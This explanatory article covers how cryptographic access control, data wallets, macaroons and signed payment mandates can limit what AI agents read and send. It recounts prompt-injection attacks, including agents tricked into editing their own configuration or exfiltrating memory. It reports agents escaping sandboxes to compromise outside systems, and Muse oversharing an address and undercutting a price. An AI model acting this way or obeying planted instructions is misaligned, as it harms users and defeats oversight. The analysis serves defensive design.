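# Cryptographic access control and user-held data wallets as limits on what an AI agent can read and transmit

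## What an AI agent can read, send and use, and where a limit can be enforced

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read data and take actions for someone, such as going through a mailbox, filling in a form or answering a stranger on a marketplace. It needs the person's data to do this, and it can make mistakes or be tricked while it has that data. Cryptographic access control and data wallets are two ways of limiting the damage. Under cryptographic access control, a request fails unless the requester holds the right keys or signed permissions. A data wallet stores personal data or credentials and lets the user control their release. Solid pods, where people store personal data and grant others access to it, are one kind. Both methods put the limit outside the agent, so it applies whatever the model outputs. How much this helps depends on what went wrong.

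### A keyboard sale without an attacker

In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, run his Facebook Marketplace listings, including one for a computer keyboard. Within a day, a buyer Robb didn't know was outside his home late at night. Muse had agreed to a pickup, given the buyer Robb's address on request, and sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account when the buyer arrived, according to the Associated Press story that ran as the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026). Robb was out. He learned of all this from a message from Muse, after the buyer had waited and left angry, TechRadar reported in *‘You gotta never do that again’*.

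The buyer asked a routine question, and nobody attacked the system. Muse was allowed to read the address because Robb had entered it in his Marketplace profile for pickups. Robb traced the disclosure to the "always allow" permissions he had granted when he first connected the agent. He had assumed that Muse would still check with him before it gave out the address or accepted an offer.

The same Los Angeles Times story reports a smaller mistake. For another item, Muse apparently suggested to a buyer that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum price he had set. Meta acknowledged the error and offered no further comment. The price concession broke a rule that Robb had stated, whereas the address went out under a permission that was too broad.

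### How an agent works, and why a written rule can fail

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an AI industry body, divides an agent into a model, a harness and tools. The model takes in one long text, its context, and produces more text. The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It assembles the context, checks the model's output for tool requests, carries them out, adds the results to the context and runs the model again. The agent's memory is a set of notes that the harness saves and adds to later contexts.

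In a sale like Robb's, the context would contain the company's instructions, the seller's wishes, the listing with its pickup address and the buyer's latest message. The model outputs a request to send the buyer a reply, and the harness sends it. If the minimum price is stated only in the context, the harness doesn't check the price in the reply against it. The model will probably keep to the minimum, but the seller has no guarantee that it will.

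Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports a test of resistance to planted instructions. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, in about 0.1% of single attempts and in 5–6% of cases after 100 attempts that adapted to its responses. These are good results, but if the lower rate carried over to real mailboxes, someone who wrote once to each of a million such agents could expect about a thousand to comply.

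A language model receives trusted instructions and untrusted data in a single stream. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by Earlence Fernandes, Somesh Jha and colleagues, contrasts this with older computer systems, where the processor can refuse to execute a region of memory that holds data. Developers have trained models to respect markers between instructions and data, but persistent attackers still get past those markers.

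An agent's configuration includes its instructions as well as the settings and permission lists inside its own software. A setting that program code checks is more reliable than an instruction in the context, but it is only as safe as the place where it is stored. In one case study by Fernandes, Jha and colleagues, an attacker could induce the coding agent Amp to modify its own configuration and then run arbitrary commands. In another, an instruction planted in the stored memories of the ChatGPT app for Mac caused the app to keep sending the user's later conversations to an attacker's server.

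An enforcement point is the component that can refuse a read, a message or a decryption. It sits outside the agent when that component is something the model's output can't rewrite, such as a separate program, another company's server or the holder of a key. Robb's minimum price would be easy to enforce this way. A gateway between Muse and Marketplace could read the figure in each offer and reject any below the minimum, even if the model had misread the rule or a buyer had persuaded it to accept less. However, the rule has to be something a program can check. "Don't claim I'm at home when I'm not" is a clear instruction, but it would be very hard to write as a filter.

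At the September launch, Meta (2026) announced that a component separate from Muse, the Sentinel, had to approve anything Muse did before it reached the internet. The Sentinel can allow an action, block it or pass it to the user for approval, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta has not explained how the Sentinel handled the message with Robb's address. An enforcement point can only apply the policy it has, and the Sentinel most likely let the message through because Robb had, without quite realising it, given a permission that covered it.

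Afterwards, Robb told Muse never to agree to a pickup without asking him, which added one more sentence to its context. He later disconnected it from most of his apps. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (November 2026) describes mandatory approval for purchases, a choice of how long other permissions last, and a security agent that checks outgoing information against the user's permissions. Axios had reported similar controls before the sale, including permissions for a single task or a limited period.

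Asking the user for permission every time is a weak way to catch the rare bad request, because people accept nearly every prompt. Meta's executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action start approving by reflex. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, though some of those approvals were surely right.

### Reading, sending and using

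Limits on an AI agent can apply to what it may read, what it may send and to whom, and what anyone may do with the data once the agent has read it. Products and news reports often use "access" for all three, but a limit on one may do very little to limit the others.

Reading is the simplest to control, because the store that holds the data can deny access, but it is also the hardest to undo. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told the Associated Press that an agent with access to a credit card account takes in the whole transaction history within seconds. The user can withdraw access later, but the Los Angeles Times quotes Bagheri as saying there is "no taking back" what the agent has seen. A mailbox also contains messages from friends and relatives, who never agreed to let an agent read them.

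Sending needs a separate limit from reading. Muse can have permission to read a person's email without permission to send any, which removes one obvious way for the contents to leave. This doesn't help much on Marketplace, where an agent has to write to buyers in order to sell. "Yes, it's still available" and a home address go through the same channel to the same person, so the enforcement point has to check the content as well as the destination to tell them apart.

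Limiting use is harder still. Robb might have wanted a data-use policy, a rule on what may be done with data after access. Such a policy could let the agent give the address only to a buyer whose pickup time he has confirmed, and for no other purpose. But by the time the rule matters, the address is already in the model's context with everything else, and the model can rephrase it, combine it with other facts or store it in memory. Information-flow control, used in CaMeL and related systems, attaches labels to data and checks them whenever the data, or anything derived from it, moves.

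A limit on what an agent can read can sometimes replace limits on what it can send and use. If the Marketplace profile had withheld the pickup address until Robb confirmed a time, Muse could not have revealed it by mistake in a message before then, because the address would not have been in its context. But Muse also could not have arranged a pickup without Robb, and he had it so that it could arrange things without him.

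### Keys, hashes and signatures

Encryption turns readable data into ciphertext, which can't be read without the right key. In symmetric encryption, the same secret key encrypts and decrypts the data. Public-key encryption uses two keys, a public one that anyone may have and a private one that its owner keeps secret.

In a toy version of RSA, a widely used public-key method, a seller's public key might be the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and the private key 7. To send the seller the number 4 in secret, someone raises it to the power 3, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder. Since 4³ = 64, the remainder is 31, which is the ciphertext. The seller raises 31 to the power 7, divides by 33 and gets 4 back as the remainder. With numbers this small, anyone can work out the private key, because 33 is easy to factor into 3 × 11. Real RSA uses numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody knows how to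 factor on an ordinary computer, and adds random padding. For a large file, software usually encrypts the file with a symmetric key and then encrypts only that short key with the recipient's public key.

The same pair of keys can produce a signature. A hash function reduces a text of any length to a short number, its hash, and nobody can in practice find a second text with the same hash. Say the seller writes "the agent may read the pickup address until Friday", and the hash of that sentence is 5. The seller raises 5 to the power 7 and divides by 33, and the remainder, 14, is the signature. Anyone with the public key can check it by calculating 14³ = 2,744 and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 5, the same as the hash. If someone changes "Friday" to "Sunday", the hash becomes, say, 8, and the signature no longer matches. Making a new one that matches requires the private key.

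A data store can therefore require a signed permission and check it without trusting the agent that presents it. Encryption also protects the data if a thief copies the whole store, because the thief can't read it without the key. Neither a signature nor encryption shows whether a request is sensible. Robb's "always allow" permission would have been just as broad if it had carried a valid signature.

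Protection also depends on who holds the key and whom it keeps out. Meta keeps users' passwords in secure storage that Muse can draw on without the model seeing them, so the model can't leak them. The company also announced a version of Muse for later in 2026 in which the agent's whole virtual machine, including the user's data and conversations, is encrypted under a key that only the user holds. That would keep Meta's staff out, but it would not have stopped Muse from sending the address in the case of the keyboard buyer, because an agent running inside the encrypted machine still needs to read the data to work with it.

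### The intruder, the bungler and the hijacked agent

An agent acts without permission when it reads or does something that nobody authorised. A possible case came up in the same month as the keyboard sale. Tom's Hardware reported in *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* that Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, found Muse copying the message database on his Mac, though he had not granted the system permission this should require. Meta disputes this, and its spokesperson Andy Stone said the feature works only if the user turns on both full disk access and a connector for messages. Whoever is right, access control is meant to prevent this kind of failure. If the database had been encrypted with a key that Muse could not obtain, Muse could not have read the copy.

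An authorised agent that errs has the permission and uses it badly. That was the keyboard sale.

A hijacked agent also has legitimate access, but an attacker has redirected its behaviour, usually by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in content the agent reads so that it follows them as if they came from its user. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email from an unknown sender with hidden instructions to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them. The attacker needs no password or malicious software. The instructions could also be planted in a web page or a shared document. CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* describes how such text can make a shopping agent ignore its spending limit.

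Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an earlier version of this problem. A compiler, a program that translates source code, ran on a commercial time-sharing computer and had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. A user who had no right to access those records ran the compiler and named the billing file as the place for its debugging output. Every permission check passed, and the compiler overwrote the file. The compiler was a deputy with its own authority, and it had no way to tell whether it was using that authority for its owner's purposes or the user's. Hardy's remedy was to make each request carry the permission it relies on, so that a user who can't write to a file can't get a deputy to do it either.

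Like the compiler, the email agent has access that the attacker lacks, in this case to the inbox. It is arguably a worse deputy, because the compiler took its instructions as explicit parameters, while an agent may take instructions from any text it reads.

The programmer Simon Willison calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally the "lethal trifecta". If an agent has all three, an attacker can use text the agent reads to make it find private data and send it out. The Frontier Model Forum reports that one proposed defence is never to let an agent have all three at once. An email agent, for example, could process mail only from trusted senders, see only part of the inbox, or write only to approved recipients. Meta credits Willison's idea as an inspiration for its own "Agents Rule of Two" for developers.

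An agent that sells things on Marketplace meets all three conditions of the trifecta because its job requires it to know the seller's address, read messages from strangers, and answer them. The trifecta describes the conditions for data theft, but an agent can also leak data by mistake, which requires only access to private data and a way to send it.

### The model as an untrusted component

Fernandes, Jha and colleagues therefore conclude that the model should be treated as untrusted, though not necessarily malicious, much as an operating system treats any program it runs, and that the system around it should enforce security. Their security argument doesn't depend on the model behaving well, so the same limits apply to a hijacked model, a mistaken one and one with aims of its own.

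In this design, every request passes through a reference monitor, a component that permits or rejects actions according to an explicit policy. The monitor must check every relevant action before it happens, and the agent must have no way to bypass or alter the monitor. Least privilege, the rule that a component should have only the permissions its task requires, limits how much can be lost.

The paper tests the idea against eleven published attacks on agents and classifies each by the security principles it broke. In all eleven, information went somewhere it should not have. Only some also involved excessive privilege or an unchecked request. The cases were chosen to illustrate the paper's position, so the count is little guide to how common each fault is in practice. It does suggest that restricting only what an agent can read would leave much of the problem unsolved. One of the attacks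 worked against Claude Code, which required human approval for many commands that could send data out but let one ordinary network utility run without it.

A serious objection is that a capable enough model will break out of whatever surrounds it. Fernandes, Jha and colleagues discuss the hardest recent example. During internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, with some of the models' own safeguards switched off, agents used a shared service for fetching software packages to communicate between sandboxes meant to be separate and to reach the open internet. They compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outsider directed them. Fernandes, Jha and colleagues reply that the containment was incomplete, because the package service could make outside requests on the agents' behalf and nobody was checking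 those requests. The package service was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. Their diagnosis is fair, but it is less reassuring about future systems, because large systems have many shared services and someone has to find every such deputy before the agents do.

The paper also raises doubts about using a second language model as the monitor, since an attacker may fool both models and nobody can prove that a model will apply a policy consistently. Meta calls the Sentinel an agent, and these doubts apply to it to the extent that a language model makes its decisions. A fixed program avoids these problems, but somebody must translate "don't share anything sensitive" into conditions the program can test. Fernandes, Jha and colleagues list reliable translation as an open research problem.

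*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) offers a framework that already does a narrower part of the job, controlling access for agents that use either programming interfaces or web pages. An application describes its data as a tree, such as a calendar divided into years, months and days. A permission pairs part of the tree with an action such as read, write or create. When the agent makes a call, AC4A intercepts it, works out which permissions the call needs and subtracts those the user has granted. If any remain, the call fails. For example, an agent with permission to read 14 and 15 October is refused if it asks to read 14 to 16 October, because the 16th isn't covered.

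This prevents some errors that no attacker caused. An agent asked to find room for a meeting might delete an existing event. In a calendar where "create" covers new events and "write" covers changes and deletions, an agent with only read and create permission can't do that. Sharma and Grossman call access control "necessary but insufficient", a prerequisite for other defences that does not itself stop prompt injection. Their guarantee assumes that users grant the right permissions and that applications correctly report what each call accesses. Even then, an agent can infer information beyond what it has permission to read. For example, an agent with permission to read this week's calendar can learn about next week from a meeting marked "weekly".

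## Attribute-based encryption: records that only certain keys can open

A permission check like AC4A's protects data only from requests that pass through it. Encryption also protects the data from a thief who copies the disk and from whoever runs the server. However, ordinary public-key encryption is an awkward way to share a large store among several readers. Goyal, Pandey and colleagues explain in *Attribute-Based Encryption for Fine-Grained Access Control of Encrypted Data* (2006) that the owner must either decrypt every requested record and pass it on, or hand over the private key, which opens all the records. Attribute-based encryption lets the owner issue keys that each open only some of the records.

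### From names to attributes

The idea grew out of encrypted mail. Before Alice can write to Bob in secret, she normally has to obtain his public key and check that it is his. In 1984, Shamir's *Identity-Based Cryptosystems and Signature Schemes* proposed using Bob's name or network address as his public key. A key generation centre would use a secret of its own to calculate the matching private key and give it to Bob on a smart card. Bob couldn't calculate it himself, because anyone able to do that for "Bob" could do it for every other name too.

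Shamir had a signature scheme that worked this way but no encryption scheme, and RSA wouldn't work. If all users shared one modulus (33 in the earlier toy example), any user with a matching pair of keys could work out the centre's secret. If each modulus came from the user's name instead, even the centre couldn't factor it.

Boneh and Franklin found a practical solution in 2001, in *Identity-Based Encryption from the Weil Pairing*. It hides numbers in points on an elliptic curve. Calculating the point from the number is easy, but recovering the number from the point is, as far as anyone knows, infeasible on an ordinary computer. A pairing combines two such points into a result that hides the product of their numbers, without revealing either number.

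The centre multiplies a public base point by its secret number and publishes the result. Bob's private key is a point derived from his name, multiplied by the same secret. Alice combines the point for Bob's name, the centre's published point and a random number of her own into a mask for her message. With the masked message, she sends the base point multiplied by her random number. Bob pairs the point Alice sent with his private key to get the same mask, then removes it from the message.

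In *Fuzzy Identity-Based Encryption* (2005), Sahai and Waters replaced the name with a set of attributes. They had iris scans in mind. Two scans of the same eye never match exactly, so their scheme lets a key open a ciphertext if the key's attributes and the ciphertext's overlap by at least a fixed amount. They noticed that a department head could use it to encrypt a document to everyone with the attributes "faculty", "systems" and "hiring-committee", and called this application attribute-based encryption.

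### Four algorithms, and two places for the policy

An attribute-based scheme consists of four algorithms. Setup produces public parameters and a master key, which the key issuer keeps. Key generation uses the master key to make a private key for one user. Encryption takes the public parameters, a message, and either a set of labels or a policy. Decryption takes the public parameters, a ciphertext and a private key, and returns the message if the key matches the ciphertext.

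In the key-policy version, which Goyal and colleagues built, each record carries labels such as "travel" and "2026", and the key contains the policy. A key for "travel AND 2026" opens records that have both labels. Bethencourt, Sahai and Waters, in *Ciphertext-Policy Attribute-Based Encryption* (2007), put the policy in the ciphertext instead. In their version, the key lists its holder's attributes, such as "doctor" and "cardiology", and each record has its own rule about who may open it.

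The choice between key-policy and ciphertext-policy encryption determines who decides who may read a record. With key-policy encryption, whoever encrypts the record chooses only its labels and has to trust the issuer to give the right keys to the right people. Ciphertext-policy encryption leaves the decision to the person encrypting the record, who knows what is in it. A hospital would probably want that. Someone who labels their own files and issues keys to their own AI agents would probably prefer key-policy encryption, because they can write a new rule for each agent without changing the files.

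Both versions allow policies built from AND, OR and thresholds such as "two of these three". Neither supports NOT directly, so the designer has to add a separate attribute for "not a doctor", and doing this for every attribute doubles the total. In the ciphertext-policy scheme, the policy is also attached to the record in readable form. The storage company can't read the record, but it can see that a cardiologist is allowed to, and can infer something about the patient from that.

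### A health record in small numbers

Suppose a hospital encrypts a record under the policy "(doctor AND cardiology) OR patient", where only this patient's key has the attribute "patient". The software picks a random secret, say 20, and splits it according to the policy. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts.

Either branch of the OR must be enough on its own, so the patient's branch and the AND branch each get the whole secret, 20. The AND requires both attributes, so the software picks a random share for "doctor", say 9, and gives "cardiology" the 11 that brings the sum to 20. Knowing only the 9 doesn't help, because the other share could be any number from 0 to 22, and each would give a different secret.

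Bethencourt and colleagues make the shares from polynomials instead of sums, which also supports threshold policies such as "two of three". For example, the line 20 + 12x has the values 32, 44 and 56 at x = 1, 2 and 3, or 9, 21 and 10 modulo 23. These three points could serve as the shares, because any two of them determine the line and therefore the secret, 20, which is its value at x = 0.

The ciphertext contains every share, but each one is hidden in a curve point, and using it requires the key component for the matching attribute.

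### Why two users can't pool their attributes

Sahai and Waters explain that giving each user one key per attribute fails because users can combine their keys to open a record that none of them may read. For example, a dermatologist has the "doctor" key and a receptionist in the heart clinic has the "cardiology" key. Neither may read the record, but together they have the numbers 9 and 11.

Bethencourt and colleagues prevent this by picking a fresh random number for each user and working it into every part of that user's key. As a toy example, suppose the issuer's master secret is 7. The mask on the record is then 7 × 20 = 140, which is 2 modulo 23.

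- A cardiologist's random number is 3, so the main part of her key is 7 + 3 = 10. Combined with the ciphertext it gives 10 × 20 = 200, or 16. This is the mask plus an unwanted 3 × 20 = 60, or 14.
- Her attribute components give her the shares multiplied by her own number: 3 × 9 = 27, or 4, and 3 × 11 = 33, or 10. They add up to 14. She subtracts that from 16 and has the mask, 2.
- The dermatologist's number is 5 and the receptionist's is 8. Their shares come out as 5 × 9 = 45, or 22, and 8 × 11 = 88, or 19, which add up to 18. Subtracting 18 from what the main part of either key gives, they get 15 or 6, and neither is the mask.

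If the two could see the numbers, they could correct for the mismatch. In the real scheme they can't correct for it, because their random numbers appear only inside curve points, so they don't know even their own.

The formal definition of security accounts for collusion by letting an attacker collect any number of private keys, as long as no single key satisfies the policy on the target record. The attacker submits two messages of equal length and receives an encryption of one of them, chosen at random. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker can guess which one noticeably more than half the time. Bethencourt and colleagues could prove this only for attackers who use just the general operations of the underlying mathematical groups. Waters (2008), in *Ciphertext-Policy Attribute-Based Encryption*, removed that restriction with a proof from concrete assumptions, while keeping ciphertext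 size and computation time proportional to the size of the policy.

### An agent that holds only a travel key

Boneh and Franklin had already described something close to this for human assistants. Bob acts as his own key issuer, and people who write to him encrypt each message under its subject line. He gives one assistant the key for "purchasing" and another the key for "human-resources", and neither can read the other's mail. Before a seven-day trip, he puts only the seven keys for those dates on his laptop, so a thief can't use it to read the rest of his mail.

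An AI agent could have a key of the same kind. Its user might label itineraries, bookings and a passport scan "travel", label a cardiologist's letters "health", and give the agent a key that opens only "travel" records. If a hotel's confirmation email contains planted instructions to look up the user's medical history, the agent may follow them and even download the encrypted letters, but it can't decrypt them.

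The attacker may still get the passport scan, because the agent can open it legitimately. A narrower key would reduce what the attacker could read, and the holder of a key can make one without going back to the issuer. In the scheme of Goyal and colleagues, someone with a key for "travel" can derive a key for "travel AND December", but the narrower key can't be used to derive the broader one.

The protection depends on accurate labels. If a travel insurance form mentions the user's heart condition and is labelled "travel", an agent whose key opens travel records can read it. Somebody also has to label years of old email. If the agent does this, it has to read everything first, and a hijacked agent could apply the wrong labels.

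### Who holds the keys

The issuer can make a key for any record. Boneh and Franklin call this inherent in identity-based mail, and it also applies to an attribute-based scheme with one master key. A dishonest issuer, or a burglar with a copy of the master key, can read everything. Shamir had also pointed out that security depends on how carefully the centre checks people's identity before it issues keys. If the hospital's personnel office registers the receptionist as a doctor, she will get a key that opens the records doctors can read.

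Boneh and Franklin's scheme can spread this power by letting several servers hold parts of the master key, so that the whole key never exists in one place. *Multi-authority Attribute Based Encryption* (Chase, 2007) showed that independent authorities can each issue keys for their own attributes, so a medical board could vouch for "doctor" and a hospital for "cardiology". For a personal store, the simplest arrangement is Bob's, where the user issues the keys. The user then doesn't have to trust a company with the master key, but can lose it.

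The agent's own key needs protection too. If it is in a file that the agent's tools can read, planted instructions could make the agent send it to an attacker, who could then open every travel record in any copy of the store without the agent. It is safer for a separate program to hold the key, decrypt records on request and pass only the text to the model. A hijacked agent can still leak the records it requests, but the attacker has to obtain each one through the agent, and the program can limit or log the requests.

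### Taking a key back

Unlike a server, which can close an account immediately, a key issuer can't delete a key stored on someone else's computer, so designers usually give keys an expiry date. In Boneh and Franklin's version, senders encrypt to Bob's address together with the current date, and Bob collects a new private key every day until he leaves the company and it stops issuing them. Bethencourt and colleagues discuss dated attributes, such as "Computer Science: Oct 17, 2006", but object that users must keep returning for new keys and that issuers and encryptors must agree on the exact dates.

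Their own solution is to put one expiry date in each key as a number. The policy on a record requires an expiry date no earlier than the day of encryption. The software turns each binary digit of the date into an attribute and builds the comparison from ANDs and ORs, at most one for each digit.

The scheme doesn't check a clock, so a key that expired on 1 June can still open records from May as long as copies exist, though it can't open a record encrypted on 2 June. To shut a former agent out of the old records completely, the owner has to decrypt them, encrypt them again under a new version of the attribute, overwrite the stored copies and issue new keys to everyone else who used the old attribute. If the attribute-based scheme protects only a file's symmetric key, re-encrypting that key may not be enough, because an agent that kept a copy of it could still read the file.

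Timings that Bethencourt and colleagues measured on their workstation suggest that the main operations for a policy with three attributes would take about 45 milliseconds per record. At that rate, re-encrypting 10,000 records would take seven or eight minutes, and a million would take more than twelve hours. Computers are much faster now, and re-encrypting one person's files is not a great burden. But hospital staff change jobs often, and each departure could mean re-encrypting everything that person could read and replacing the keys of all their colleagues in the department.

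The security definition doesn't model policy changes, so a proof that a scheme meets it doesn't cover them. *A Framework for the Cryptographic Enforcement of Information Flow Policies* (Alderman, Crampton and Farley, 2017) argues more broadly that much of the research concentrates on particular encryption methods and key generation, and fails to model the access control system as a whole. It offers a framework for proving that a whole system enforces a read-only policy.

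### Quantum computers and the lattice results of 2026

A health record stays sensitive for decades, and a thief can store a copy until somebody finds a way to open it. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* (2026) calls this approach "harvest-now, decrypt-later". Schemes built on pairings are exposed to it because a large quantum computer could recover the hidden numbers from curve points. With the 2007 scheme, a thief who had such a computer could calculate the master key from the public parameters alone and open every record encrypted under them. Moving to a stronger scheme later would not protect the stolen copy.

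There may also be nearer dangers. On 2 December 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The discoveries are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether they affect pairings.

Cryptographers have also built attribute-based encryption from lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some lattice problems appear to be hard even for quantum computers. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that structured lattices have extra algebraic properties that make encryption more efficient, and that the most practical known attacks ignore those properties.

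On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits them. For lattices with a fixed number of structured components, the number of steps grows roughly as n to the power log n, where n is the size, or degree, of each component. If n doubles from 256 to 512, a step count of that form rises from about 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, while a step count of 2ⁿ would rise from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². These figures illustrate only the rate of growth. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) puts the actual number far above 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations for even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the US standards for establishing shared keys and for signatures. Both standards keep n at 256 and add components to increase security, so their stronger versions don't increase n, which is where the new method gains most.

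The group, a panel of independent cryptographers, concluded that the attack falls far short of breaking these standards. It expects improved attacks soon but leaves open whether they will reduce the computation needed to break practical systems. Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and the group regards Anthropic's other findings as meaningful evidence that mainstream systems based on them are secure. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices.

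On 3 December the US standards agency, NIST (2026), announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to move to them faster. The federal schedule in force at the time, described in MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, gave agencies until 2030 or 2031 to move their most important systems and until 2035 to move the rest. NIST plans to retire the older methods sooner but has given no new dates, Biometric Update reports.

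The review group's assessment and NIST's confidence do not extend to attribute-based encryption. ML-KEM establishes shared keys and ML-DSA produces signatures, so a wallet provider that adopts them could protect its connections and signatures while its stored records still depend on pairings. A lattice-based replacement would need its own analysis for the lattices and sizes it uses.

### What a key can't check

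Decryption takes the public parameters, a ciphertext and a private key, but not the reason for opening the record. The calculation is the same whether an agent opens the passport scan to check its user in for a flight or because a hotel email told it to send the passport number to a stranger. Once the file is open, the number is plain text in the model's context, and the travel key no longer limits where it goes. Access control encryption addresses sending, and AgentCrypt applies identity-based encryption to what an agent retrieves or produces.

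## Macaroons and payment mandates: permissions an agent can narrow but not widen

A capability token is data that gives its holder a specific permission. The holder presents it to a server with every request, so the server can check things that decryption can't, such as the time or whether the request is to read or delete.

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduces a token of this kind for cloud services. It was designed to improve on the browser cookie, which gives anyone who holds it all of its owner's permissions. A macaroon carries a list of limits, called caveats, and anyone who holds the token can add to the list without asking the server.

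### A chain of keyed hashes

Macaroons rely on a keyed hash, which turns a secret key and a message into a short number called a tag. Nobody can produce the right tag without the key, and the tag doesn't reveal the key.

A toy version gives each message a number, adds that number to the key, squares the sum and keeps the remainder after division by 101. Suppose a data store has the secret key 20 and issues token number 17 to its owner, covering everything in the store.

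- **The whole store.** 20 + 17 = 37, and 37² = 1,369, which leaves 56. The token consists of the number 17 and the tag 56.
- **One folder.** The owner's software adds the line "folder = travel", whose number is 5, and uses the old tag as the key. 56 + 5 = 61, and 61² = 3,721, which leaves 85. The new token has the number 17, the folder line and the tag 85, but no longer the tag 56.
- **One hour.** At 14:00 the software adds "before 15:00", whose number is 8. 85 + 8 = 93, and 93² = 8,649, which leaves 64. The agent gets the number 17, both lines and the tag 64.

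When the agent asks at 14:30 for a hotel booking, the store starts from its key, repeats the three calculations and gets 64, which matches the number on the token. Then it checks the folder and the time. If the agent deletes "before 15:00" from its token, the store calculates 85, which doesn't match the 64 on the token, and refuses the request.

To remove the limit, the agent would need the tag 85, but it has only a number calculated from that tag. With numbers this small, it could try all 101 remainders and narrow the tag down to two candidates, 0 and 85. Real macaroons use a standard keyed hash called HMAC, whose tags can be 128 bits long, and nobody knows how to work backwards from one of those tags to the one before it.

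The agent can easily add a limit by using 64 as the key for another line. It might add "read only" before passing the token to a helper agent that summarises bookings. Adding "before 17:00" would not give the agent more access, because every line has to hold.

Narrowing a token protects the owner only if the agent never had the broader one. An agent that receives the token for the whole store and narrows it for a helper still has the tag 56, and so does anyone who hijacks that agent. The owner, or a program the agent can't control, must therefore narrow the token before the agent receives it.

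A caveat can also require proof from a third party, such as a login service. Whoever adds the caveat picks a fresh key and puts two encrypted copies of it in the token, one for the login service and one for the store. If the user is still logged in, the login service uses the key to make a second, short-lived macaroon confirming this, which the store checks with its copy of the key. Once the user logs out, the agent can't get a new confirmation, so its access ends when the last one expires.

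Such confirmations can expire within seconds because they take so little computation to make. On the server that Birgisson and colleagues used, an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds and an RSA signature took 458. But checking a macaroon requires the key that made it, so a shop couldn't check one from a user's bank unless the bank shared that key, which would also let the shop forge macaroons.

### What a thief can do with the token

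A basic macaroon is a bearer token, so the server accepts it from anyone who presents it. If planted instructions make the agent send its token to an attacker at 14:20, the attacker can read the travel folder for the next 40 minutes. With the original token, the attacker could read the whole store until somebody noticed.

Birgisson and colleagues describe a caveat that makes a stolen token less useful. The caveat names a public key, and every request must come with a message signed by the matching private key. A thief who has copied only the token can't sign. Each message should include something new, such as a random number from the server, so that a thief can't reuse an old signed message. Like a decryption key, the private key has to stay out of reach of the agent's tools.

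However, this doesn't help against an attacker who, instead of stealing the token, tells the agent what to request. The agent's software signs the request as usual, so the store can't distinguish it from a legitimate one.

### OAuth scopes and agents' permissions in 2026

Many web services grant permissions through OAuth 2.0, the framework commonly used when an app requests access to your calendar. The app receives an access token with one or more scopes, which are labels such as "read calendar". The service defines these scopes in advance, so a user usually can't add a limit such as "only this week". *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) argues that OAuth lacks the granularity and context awareness that agents need when they put together tasks involving payments or confidential documents.

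The two approaches are compatible. Birgisson and colleagues suggest building OAuth tokens as macaroons so that the holder can narrow a token's scope. In the slides *Macaroons* (2024), Madden shows OAuth's scope, intended recipient, expiry time and key binding as caveats, but lists the lack of a standard as a reason not to use macaroons.

In 2026, agents' permissions range from Muse's approvals for a single task to full control of a wallet. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that trade and pay, describes OpenClaw, an open-source framework in which a language model may directly control the private keys to a cryptocurrency wallet, a permission with no caveats.

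### Signed mandates for a purchase

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, in September 2025. More than 60 firms supported the launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. AP2 calls its permissions mandates and uses public-key signatures, so a merchant can check a mandate without being able to forge one. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes the current version, in which a Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and a Payment Mandate covers how it may pay.

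If the user is present, the agent builds a cart and the merchant signs it. The agent asks a credential provider, such as a digital wallet, for the user's payment options and picks one. A "trusted surface", a screen that no language model may run, then shows the user the cart and the payment. After the user confirms, perhaps with a fingerprint, the trusted surface signs both mandates with the user's key or, in a simpler variant, with a key belonging to the agent's provider. Both mandates contain a hash of the merchant's signed cart, so nobody can attach the payment to a different cart.

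A user who won't be present at the purchase can approve "open" mandates in advance. These state conditions and name the agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable cart, it signs "closed" mandates for that cart with its private key and presents both kinds. Anyone who steals an open mandate can't use it without the agent's private key.

In a sample from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a user authorises an agent to buy one pair of gold SuperShoe trainers in women's size 9, from one named merchant, for at most $200, within one hour. The agent finds them for $199 and signs. If they cost $205, the credential provider would have to refuse.

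| Party | What it receives | What it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | Checkout Mandate with the items and price, and a payment token | The approval covers this cart, and the cart meets the user's conditions |
| Credential provider and, where involved, the card network or bank | Payment Mandate with the payee, amount, payment method and a hash of the cart | The approval covers this payment, and the payment is within the user's limits |
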